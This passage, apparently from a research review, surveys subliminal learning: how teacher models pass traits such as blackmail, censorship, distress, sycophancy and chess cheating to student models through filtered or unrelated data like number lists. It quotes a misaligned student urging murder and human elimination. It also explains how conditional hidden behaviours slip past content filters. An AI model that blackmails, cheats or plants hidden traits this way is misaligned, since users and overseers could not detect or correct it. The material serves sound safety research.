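| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student trained on all completions | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Student with the relevant prompts dropped | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Student with another teacher's answers to relevant prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

Replacing Gemma's answers to the 844 role-play prompts with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in only 2% of runs, removed most of the increase in blackmail. The trained students' blackmail rate of 25.8% is fairly reliable by the standards of this field, since it comes from 450 runs over three training seeds, with a range of 21 to 31%. However, the increase is measured against an untrained student, which is a weaker comparison than a student trained by a neutral teacher.

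The censorship experiment better shows why replacement works. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as sensitive to China, so there was almost nothing to drop. The researcher instead kept the original data and added 660 new prompts about China. The student's denials fell to about 5% when the honest Gemma 3 27B answered these prompts, but rose to 48% when Qwen did. Good examples on the right subject were therefore enough to suppress the behaviour, even though the training data still contained all of Qwen's other text.

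Unlike in Google DeepMind's study, negative emotion also passed from teacher to student in the follow-up. The teacher was Gemma 3 27B, one of the models most prone to distress, which may explain the difference. After a filter removed all 1,011 examples with any sign of negative emotion, the student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, still scored 0.68 out of 10. This score was mild and much lower than the teacher's, but well above that of a student trained on text from Llama 3.1 70B, and the gap remained after adjusting for response length.

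Transfer also depended on the student model. Gemma 4's blackmail did not pass to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs, or to Llama-3.2-3B, which mostly could not follow the scenario.

Censorship doesn't always transfer either. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI Models Can Be Undone, New Research Shows* reports that the AI company CTGT trained a student for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The teacher refused sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, but the student did not inherit this behaviour. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer, but the training data may be the reason. Outputs about valuations and options pricing show little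 of how a teacher handles general questions, whereas OLMo's prompts cover many subjects. Early work building on the follow-up suggests that censorship may transfer through a teacher's answers about general politics that don't mention China.

### Why filtering might fail

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples. A teacher that is often distressed may write slightly gloomy answers that no rater would flag, and the student may generalise from them. If so, stricter filtering should help. The follow-up tested this by removing every example flagged in any of several rating passes, nearly doubling the total removed to 1,988. The student's distress score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, within the variation between training runs. Most of the additional examples were borderline, with 93% never rated above 2 out of 10. Even fainter traces could remain in the rest of the data, but a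 developer probably couldn't filter them out without discarding most of that data.

Another explanation is that the student infers a persona. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning narrows down which kind of assistant to be. If Gemini's ordinary answers resemble those of an assistant that would also doubt the date, a student trained on them may adopt the whole persona, including traits that never appear in the training data. Filtering out the date examples would still leave plenty of evidence for that persona.

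In one version of this idea, the student comes to identify as Gemini and then behaves in line with what its pretraining data said about Gemini. The follow-up provides evidence against a similar explanation for negative emotion. When the researcher removed every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but still expressed just as much distress. The student might still pick up a character from the style of the text without naming it.

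Rosser and Lee provide the most detailed evidence for the persona explanation in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*. They trained an adapter for OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to rank the training examples by their likely influence, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. They also retrained it after removing the same number of examples at random.

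Targeted removal of training examples generally reduced a behavior no more than random removal did, except for refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked most influential did not make the model use such phrases less. Students trained only on coding problems also learned to present both sides and to lean towards politically liberal answers. Solutions to coding problems are unlikely to have taught either behavior directly.

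Filtering with these ranking methods can work well when a fault comes from a distinct group of examples. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made the student give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model rated most suspicious reduced this to zero, while random removal reduced it only to 13.9%.

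Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the behaviours they studied were already part of an assistant persona in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo 3 goes through an intermediate stage of training on text that includes instructions and reasoning traces, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data after that may bring out the persona. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version without this stage. But those students were only lightly trained, and gave usable assistant-like answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

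This can't fully explain the Gemini results, because the same base model acquired or lost date confusion depending on its teacher. The persona explanation would also have to assume that different teachers' writing brings out different personas. Date confusion rose smoothly with the amount of Gemini text, which Google DeepMind treats as mild evidence for such a process. The evidence is very mild, because mild traces or hidden signals would also accumulate as a student sees more of its teacher's text. The differences between the three traits count against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which the student learns to be Gemini-like in general and acquires all the traits together.

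### Do different base models rule out hidden signals?

The remaining explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from patterns in the teacher's text that are unrelated to the trait's meaning. Google DeepMind argues against this explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different random weights. The argument relies on earlier experiments, mostly with lists of numbers, in which Anthropic and its collaborators found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

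That restriction may not hold for ordinary language. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes later work in which natural-language text passed a trait between different architectures. That work suggests that most earlier attempts failed partly because they used numbers.

Tang and Yen (2026) tested this more directly in *Imprinting*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. These two teachers and the unmodified model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained students from other base models on each of the three sets of answers, then tested them on workplace decisions in which meeting a goal would put people at risk. The table shows how often two of the students chose to avoid the harm.

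| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

This comparison is much cleaner than Google DeepMind's because it includes an unmodified teacher, and all three teachers came from the same model and solved the same problems. Learning from the harm-accepting teacher lowered harm avoidance by about 15 percentage points in one student and 17 in the other. The Granite student is an IBM model, so a starting point shared with the teacher can't account for its result. The effect was weaker and less consistent when Tang and Yen used teachers based on a Mistral model.

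Much of the signal was in tokens that a content filter would not flag. At about 2% of positions, the two modified teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "the". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the two teachers' students by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions. Neither paraphrasing the answers with another model nor later training on safety preferences removed the gap, though the safety training made the students more careful overall.

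It is uncertain whether this is subliminal learning in the original sense. Small differences in wording might reflect a teacher's attitude to risk in a way that any model could pick up, which would make them a very faint form of mild trace. But the result undermines the inference from different initialisations. Different initialisations rule out only signals that require a shared starting point, and Tang and Yen show that a disposition can pass through apparently unrelated text without one.

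Google DeepMind's other argument is that students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. This doesn't rule out hidden signals either, since a signal can push a student in its teacher's direction without reproducing the teacher's exact rate. The replacement experiment is also inconclusive, because 734 direct examples of how to handle dates could override a weak signal spread through the other 9,266 completions. A better test would be to train date confusion out of a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, have both versions answer prompts unrelated to dates, and compare students trained on each set of answers.

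## Traits passed on through number sequences

Google DeepMind's argument about different initial weights relies on a discovery that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published as *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student began to favour owls too. Filtering out references to owls doesn't help, because the lists contain only numbers.

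### The owl experiment

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the original public code on freely available models. They give the teacher its trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then show it a few numbers and ask for up to ten more. They collect 30,000 completions, discard any that contain anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher, but without the owl prompt. The researchers train it on these lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. A control student gets the same training on numbers from the model without the prompt.

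In the original study, GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student. The owl teacher's student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the neutral teacher's student, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. The students differed only in which teacher wrote their numbers, so the difference of about 48 percentage points came from the teacher.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from neutral ones. It barely beat chance, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50. A more powerful classifier might do better.

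Cloud and colleagues also replaced the numbers with computer code and with reasoning traces, which are closer to what developers use for distillation but harder to clean. Zhao and Zhong (2026) ran later versions of both tests in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They asked for code without comments or unusual variable names and discarded any program that mentioned the trait. They kept only mathematics solutions that had correct answers, and removed sentences that mentioned the trait.

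In the most worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, tending towards harmful aims and advice. Live Science quotes a student that recommended murder to someone fed up with her husband and proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Quotations like these don't show how often a student behaves this way. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the misalignment that passes through unrelated data as modest and diffuse, in that the student gets generally worse but doesn't acquire a specific harmful disposition.

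### How reliable the effect is

The effect depends heavily on the model. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Morgulis and Hewitt tested nine animals in four small models, and prompted teachers had a meaningful effect only in Qwen2.5-7B. In the reproduction, Qwen showed a large effect, Gemma a smaller one, and Ministral almost none.

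Results also vary between traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested actors and politicians as well as animals, and found that preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen's control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that favored Trump. But students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control. Replacing the numbers with chess moves generally weakened the effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller shift in models that also process images, from 30.5% to 40.4% for pandas.

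The reproduction's results are less certain than they look. After training on number sequences from an animal-loving teacher, Qwen gave a proper answer to the question only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control, so the training disrupted its answers generally as well as changing its preferences. The researchers also used the same dataset for all five training runs of each trait, so the reported error bars leave out the variation between datasets and are probably too narrow. All the students were adapters, and researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on that.

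Transfer failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues could not pass the love of owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Dubiński and colleagues found that an ability also failed to transfer between different base models. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student from the same base model improved at counting, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, because training it directly raised its score to 80.9%.

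### Reading digits after training on noise

Language models from different companies differ in much more than their starting weights, so Cloud and colleagues isolated the effect of those weights with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Several groups have repeated the experiment. In Madl's version (*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, 2026), the network has one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning, all of which depend on the same hidden layers.

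The teacher learns to read digits using only its ten digit outputs. This training changes its hidden layers, which also changes its extra outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then read digits, although it never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students averaged 55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

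Madl tested whether training on noise simply makes a network better at recognizing digits. He trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that each digit had the wrong name, and their students learned the scrambled names. Students that started from different random weights stayed at chance, although they had the same architecture as the teacher.

### What shared starting weights guarantee

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain these results. For squared loss, the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's training move it to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of outputs that the student has to match, on any inputs the experimenter likes. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight, measured at $\theta_0$. If $d$ is small, then

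$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd.$$

The student's loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's:

$$L_S(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2.$$

At the start, its gradient is $J^\top\big(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0+d)\big) \approx -J^\top J d$. A step of small size $\eta$ against the gradient therefore moves the student by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

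The inner product of two vectors is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. For the student's step and the teacher's movement, it is

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's movement. The inner product is zero only if $Jd = 0$, which means that, to first order, the teacher's training didn't change the outputs that the student copies. The inputs affect only $J$, so they can be noise.

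There is also a consequence for the teacher's own loss $L_T$, the quantity that its training pushed down. Suppose the teacher took one small gradient step, so that $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes $L_T$ by about

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top \Delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, d^\top \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

So the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without having seen it.

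A model with two weights shows why the second result needs the extra assumption. Suppose its only output is $w_1 + 2w_2$ and the teacher has moved by $d = (3, -1)$. The output rises by 1, and the student moves in the direction $(1, 2)$. The inner product is $3 - 2 = 1$, which is positive, as expected, but the student's second weight goes up while the teacher's went down. If a trait depended only on a low second weight, this student would move away from it. This can't happen if $d$ is a single gradient step on the trait's loss, because then the teacher would have changed only its second weight.

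### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers only one training step, but real students take thousands. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, explain that $J$ changes as the student's parameters change, so later steps may go in other directions. In their digit experiments, students improved as the teacher moved further from its initial parameters, up to a point, and then got worse. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* tracked whether the student's training gradient also pointed towards better digit reading. It did on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the training gradient and the digit-reading gradient was only 0.008, so they were nearly perpendicular. Many tiny improvements seem to have added up, though no theorem guaranteed that they would.

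The first step can also be useless, because $Jd$ may be close to zero in the direction that matters. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students with a narrow, simple network made this mistake about 41% as often as their teachers, while students with a convolutional network, which processes images patch by patch, hardly ever did.

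Filtering the text moves the experiment further from the theorem's assumptions, so the inequality need not hold. A student of the owl teacher sees sampled tokens, not the teacher's probabilities. This makes little difference when averaged over enough samples, since Madl gives a similar formula for losses based on probabilities. But a filter changes which samples the student sees, so the average target is no longer the teacher's own distribution.

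The owl experiment differs from the theorem's setup in a more basic way. The teacher's preference comes from a prompt, so its weights have not changed and $d$ is zero. To apply the theorem, we have to assume that some small change in the weights would have much the same effect as the prompt. That may well be true, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes something similar, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

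If the models have different starting weights, the student has its own Jacobian, and the initial gap between its outputs and the teacher's includes every other difference between them. The inner product could then have either sign, so transfer is possible but no longer guaranteed. Madl raised the probability of a single word in a Pythia model and left that word out of the student's loss. Students based on RedPajama, a separately pretrained model, still gave the word an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for students that shared the teacher's base. They probably learned it through related words that were still in the loss, such as "eight" and "nine" for "seven".

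Ordinary prose may pass on traits in a similar way. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a trait passed between different base models through natural language, but the filter had missed associations with the trait. Shared weights seem to matter most when the data are unrelated in meaning to the trait. Tang and Yen's science answers are harder to explain because nobody has identified an association in them that would account for the transfer.

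### Students that acquire a neighbouring trait

Most of these experiments check only whether the student names the teacher's own favourite. Zhao and Zhong also measured what happened to the alternatives. They used 30 traits in each category, such as 30 colours, and trained one student for each teacher. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, their measure is

$$\text{SL}(z, z') = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}.$$

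The first probability is the student's after training, and the second is the student's before training. A gain of 1 (in units called nats) means the probability became about 2.7 times as large. Each experiment used 30 teachers and 30 answers, which gives a table of 900 gains. The researchers ran 30 experiments, covering cities, animals and colours in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training data included two-digit numbers, chemical symbols, random tokens, mathematics solutions and Python code. The teacher and student always started from the same weights.

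When a teacher preferred emerald, its student's preference for green rose more than its preference for emerald. The student of a teacher that preferred vermilion gained 0.16 nats for vermilion and 10.89 for red compared with a control student, which made red about 50,000 times as probable. The two colours rose together for the first 50 training steps, and then red rose further.

To look for a general pattern, the researchers sorted each category into six groups, such as families of hues or regions of the world. They subtracted the average for each teacher and each answer to remove shifts that all the students shared. In all 30 experiments, a student's gains were larger for other traits in its teacher's group than for traits outside it, by 0.03 to 5.84 nats. The pattern of transfer between groups was similar across models, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46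 for animals.

Zhao and Zhong also report that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. The teacher's trait still came first in 25% of cases, compared with the 3% (1 in 30) expected if it made no difference. The count also uses gains over the untrained model, and training on numbers shifts preferences whichever teacher writes them. Early in one experiment, the probability of blue, the model's usual favourite, fell for 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours rose. Shifts like this may explain why another trait came first in some of the 678 cases. The clusters are better evidence because the subtraction removes these shifts.

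Teachers also have more than one trait at a time. When Zhao and Zhong told a teacher to love two colours, the student sometimes gained a preference for one and lost preference for the other, relative to a control. This happened in 22% of pairs whose prompts affected the model similarly, and in 58% of pairs whose prompts had opposed effects. An experimenter who finds that one trait did not pass may therefore have missed a related trait that did. This might explain some of the apparent failures in the reproduction, such as those for elephants and tigers, though van der Weijden and colleagues did not check.

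### From preferences to reasoning biases

A preference for owls is a simple trait to transmit. The question "What is your favourite animal?" has no correct answer, and a student model can show the trait by giving one word a higher probability. According to Nature Asia's notice about the study, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity of the traits is a limitation.

A reasoning bias such as anchoring is more complicated, because the student has to learn to change its answer according to an irrelevant detail in the question. Morgulis and Hewitt found that prompted teachers could not pass on even slightly longer statements, such as "AI is superior to humans".

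Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that more complicated behaviour can pass through unrelated data, at least between models with the same base.

| Behaviour | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to everyday instructions | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% (neutral teacher's student) |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (same student, male names) |
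| Trying to cheat at chess | Numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% (control students) |

The French result is the most relevant to reasoning biases, because the student learned a condition as well as a response, from data that contained neither names nor French. But transfer was much harder than for owls. In the French and chess experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities and not just its text. For the French rule, the researchers also kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. A student trained on ordinary sampled numbers needed 50 times as many lists, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

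Sycophancy is the closest anyone has come to passing on an error of judgement. Madl measured it as agreement with false claims minus agreement with true ones, so a general tendency to agree cancels out. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, even though its training loss excluded words of agreement and correction, such as "yes" and "no". However, the student's training prompts were users' factual claims, so Madl doesn't describe the result as transfer through unrelated data.

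Preference data can also transmit sycophancy, as in the OLMo experiments by Blank and colleagues, but those used ordinary chat responses rather than number sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select such data. A model scores each pair of responses by how much an instruction to be sycophantic would strengthen its preference for the chosen one. Training on the highest-scoring pairs makes a student sycophantic even though the pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, and this works across different student models. But the method isn't reliable. When Blank and colleagues applied it to pairs written by one strong and one weak model, the selected pairs produced hardly more sycophancy than random ones. Vir and Bhatnagar tested number lists, but without a control rate their result can't show whether the lists transmit sycophancy.

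No published study appears to have shown anchoring, framing or confirmation bias passing through unrelated data. The French result suggests this is possible in principle. A convincing test would compare students of a biased teacher with students of a matched neutral teacher on paired control and treatment questions. Number lists would be poor training data for testing anchoring. The teacher continues a list that starts with numbers it was given, so an anchored teacher might stay closer to them, and its student would then learn from direct examples of the bias.

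## Why number sequences carry a trait, and whether adapters are the cause

A teacher that loves owls must write slightly different numbers from a neutral teacher, or its student could not pick up the preference. The theorem about shared starting weights suggests why training on those numbers might make the student more like the teacher, but it doesn't show which numbers matter or what changes inside the student. Researchers disagree about both, and one group concluded that the whole effect is a by-product of training with adapters.

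### Entangled and divergent tokens

An early explanation links particular numbers to particular animals. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal representation at each position has only a few thousand dimensions. The model therefore can't adjust every token's probability separately, and raising one raises some others. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a 2025 blog post by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, calls tokens linked in this way entangled. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher told to love owls will write "087" a little more often. A student that learns to write "087" more often will then also become more likely to say "owl".

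Zur and colleagues produced the link without training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists of most animal-loving teachers. These numbers tend to have low probabilities, so the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, which leaves much of the effect unexplained.

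Simon Schrodi and colleagues then left entangled tokens out of the training data and found that students still acquired the preference. They traced the signal to divergent tokens, the few positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might write the same list except for the fifth number. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these positions out of the loss eliminated the effect. Divergent tokens show where the signal is in the data, but they don't explain why learning a different fifth number should make a model fond of owls.

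The differences can be very small and still add up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, score each list by its preference gap. With one neutral prompt for comparison (they average over several), the gap for a list $r$ is

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

The average of $G$ over lists that the biased teacher writes equals the KL divergence between the teacher's outputs with and without the bias, so it is positive whenever the biased prompt changes the distribution of numbers even slightly. Suppose a neutral teacher chooses between two numbers with equal probability, and an owl-loving teacher chooses them 51% and 49% of the time. The average gap is only 0.0002 nats per number, which is too small to notice in one list. Over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, it adds up to about 20 nats, which makes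 the whole dataset hundreds of millions of times more probable under the owl prompt than under the neutral one.

In the experiments, a single list's gap only weakly predicted how far training on that list would move the student towards the trait (correlations between 0.05 and 0.27). When Liu and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85.

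### The rank curve

The claim that adapters are responsible comes from Nief and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with adapters of different ranks, and others with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. For each setting they used six datasets of 10,000 lists, generated with different random seeds, and asked each of 50 questions about the student's favourite animal 100 times.

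The share of answers mentioning wolves, in students of a teacher model that preferred wolves, rose from 1.2% at LoRA rank 1 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The share also rose and then fell for other animals, peaking at rank 8 for cats (39.0%) and rank 128 for eagles (71.9%). The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and the researchers concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They argue that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning the number patterns directly or by acquiring a preference that happens to produce them, and that adapters of certain ranks favour the preference.

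However, they used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this produced the rising half of the curve. With the usual scaling, low-rank adapters need a larger learning rate, and at the shared rate they barely changed during training. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

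Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference, but it needed much more data. Transmitting a preference for cats took 500,000 different lists, and a preference for dogs took a million. The student of an owl-loving teacher reached 86% after a million lists. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times was a poor substitute, because the students memorised them within a few passes.

Feng and colleagues think that the preference is a simple change to the model, and that anything favouring simple changes will favour it. A student with many free weights can memorise a small dataset instead, but memorising gets harder with every new list. They tested this by adding a penalty that keeps an adapter's weights small. In a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists, the penalty raised the rate of naming cats from zero to about 80%. A low rank therefore seems to be one of several constraints with the same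 effect. Developers often use such constraints to stop a model from changing too much, but here they strengthen an unwanted change.

These figures show how much can pass from teacher to student, which may be more than usually does. For each rank, the researchers reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while leaving the student coherent. A developer who doesn't know about the preference would be more likely to pick the learning rate at which the student best predicts unseen lists. When Feng and colleagues did that, transfer still declined as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

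The digit-reading experiment also counts against the artefact claim, because its students used no adapters. When Feng and colleagues gave such students adapters and many noise images, accuracy rose with rank up to about 16 and then levelled off. Telling ten digits apart probably requires a more complicated change than liking cats does, so a rank-1 adapter is too small for it. Higher ranks and full training needed more images to reach the same accuracy, just as they needed more number lists in the language-model experiments.

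Complexity probably matters for reasoning biases too. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a student learns to answer in French when the prompt has a female name. This rule transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and never under full fine-tuning, even though the fully tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities just as well. Anchoring is also a conditional behaviour, so the settings that work best for owls may be poor for testing it. But the experiment had only one French-speaking teacher, whose adapter had rank 8, so the best rank for students may reflect how the researchers made the teacher.

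Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require adapters, though with 10,000 lists, whether the effect is detectable can depend on them. The original GPT-4.1 results can't show whether adapters played a role, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

### A preference tied to the system prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show its new preference only under the system prompt used in training. They compared Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud," with a version that replaced the names with ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table shows how often students of the wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, in percent.

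| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, the rate of wolf answers reached 97.9%. The 8.9% baseline is probably too low for this comparison. Students trained with other prompts gave wolf answers 15 to 20% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, whatever their rank, and the untrained model probably would too. Even so, matching the prompts seems to have added almost 80 percentage points.

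A matching prompt isn't always enough to pass on the trait. Under the ChatGPT prompt, students of the cat-loving and owl-loving teachers never named their teacher's animal more than 1.5% of the time. The evidence is mixed for Nief and colleagues' suggestion that a prompt works best when it names someone or something. A prompt naming Claude raised the peak for owls from 21% to 42%, but for eagles it reached only 15%, while a nonsense prompt about ceiling fans and umbrellas reached up to 46%.

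To find where the preference arises, the researchers switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens while the student was answering. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else left very little. At that word, it was enough to switch on the adapter in the feedforward parts of the first half of the layers, which usually supply facts about a name. When the system prompt was empty, the effect moved to the formatting markers that appear in every conversation, and training without those markers removed it.

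The student seems to have attached the preference to whatever text came before every list of numbers, so an experimenter who tests it under another prompt could easily conclude that nothing passed from the teacher. The form of the question can also hide the preference. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but still mention the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. This might explain why wolf answers fell to about 1% in some students in the table.

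### Learning the teacher's steering vector

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector. A system prompt such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's activations on every question, including requests for numbers. If the change is roughly the same each time, the prompt acts like a steering vector. The student, which has no such prompt, can imitate the teacher's numbers by learning to add a similar vector to its own activations.

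To extract the teacher's vector, the researchers gave the original model the same number prompts with and without the instruction to love cats. They recorded its activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and averaged the difference. Let $x$ be a number prompt, $h_0$ the original model's activations and $h_S$ the student's. With $\mathbb{E}_x$ for the average over prompts, the two vectors are

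$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

The first vector measures what the instruction does to the original model, and the second measures what training did to the student. The researchers compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity rose steadily during training but stayed around 0.1 for control students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The vectors for different traits have a lot in common because they all come from number prompts. After the researchers subtracted this shared part, each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and was nearly perpendicular to most of the others.

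They also removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it was writing numbers. Its student then acquired almost no preference, even though the teacher still had the cat prompt. A teacher given the vector instead of the prompt did pass on the preference. In the student, undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the preference. The researchers accept that the vector doesn't explain everything, since in Qwen neither adding it nor removing it accounted for the whole effect.

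A student can learn the vector without any visible change in its preferences. Suppose a vector makes a model more likely to say "cat" and, because of how the model's weights happen to be set, also more likely to write 613. A student that sees only the numbers can learn this vector because it helps predict 613, and will then say "cat" more often too. Another vector might make 613 more likely without changing how often the model names any animal. The student would learn that vector too, since it is just as useful for predicting the numbers, but its answers to questions about animals would not change.

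The researchers tested this by steering teachers with random vectors. The students learned the vectors, reaching similarities above 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps, but showed no trait. The same happened with vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang that had hardly changed the teacher's own style.

This could explain why some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the better the teacher's vector steered the original model, the more strongly the student tended to acquire the preference (a correlation of 0.75). Rabbits, frogs, giraffes and raccoons scored zero on steering and did not transfer. But Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model, using rank-1 adapters and higher learning rates, so a steering score of zero doesn't show that a trait can't transfer. It may only mean that the extracted vector approximated the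 prompt poorly.

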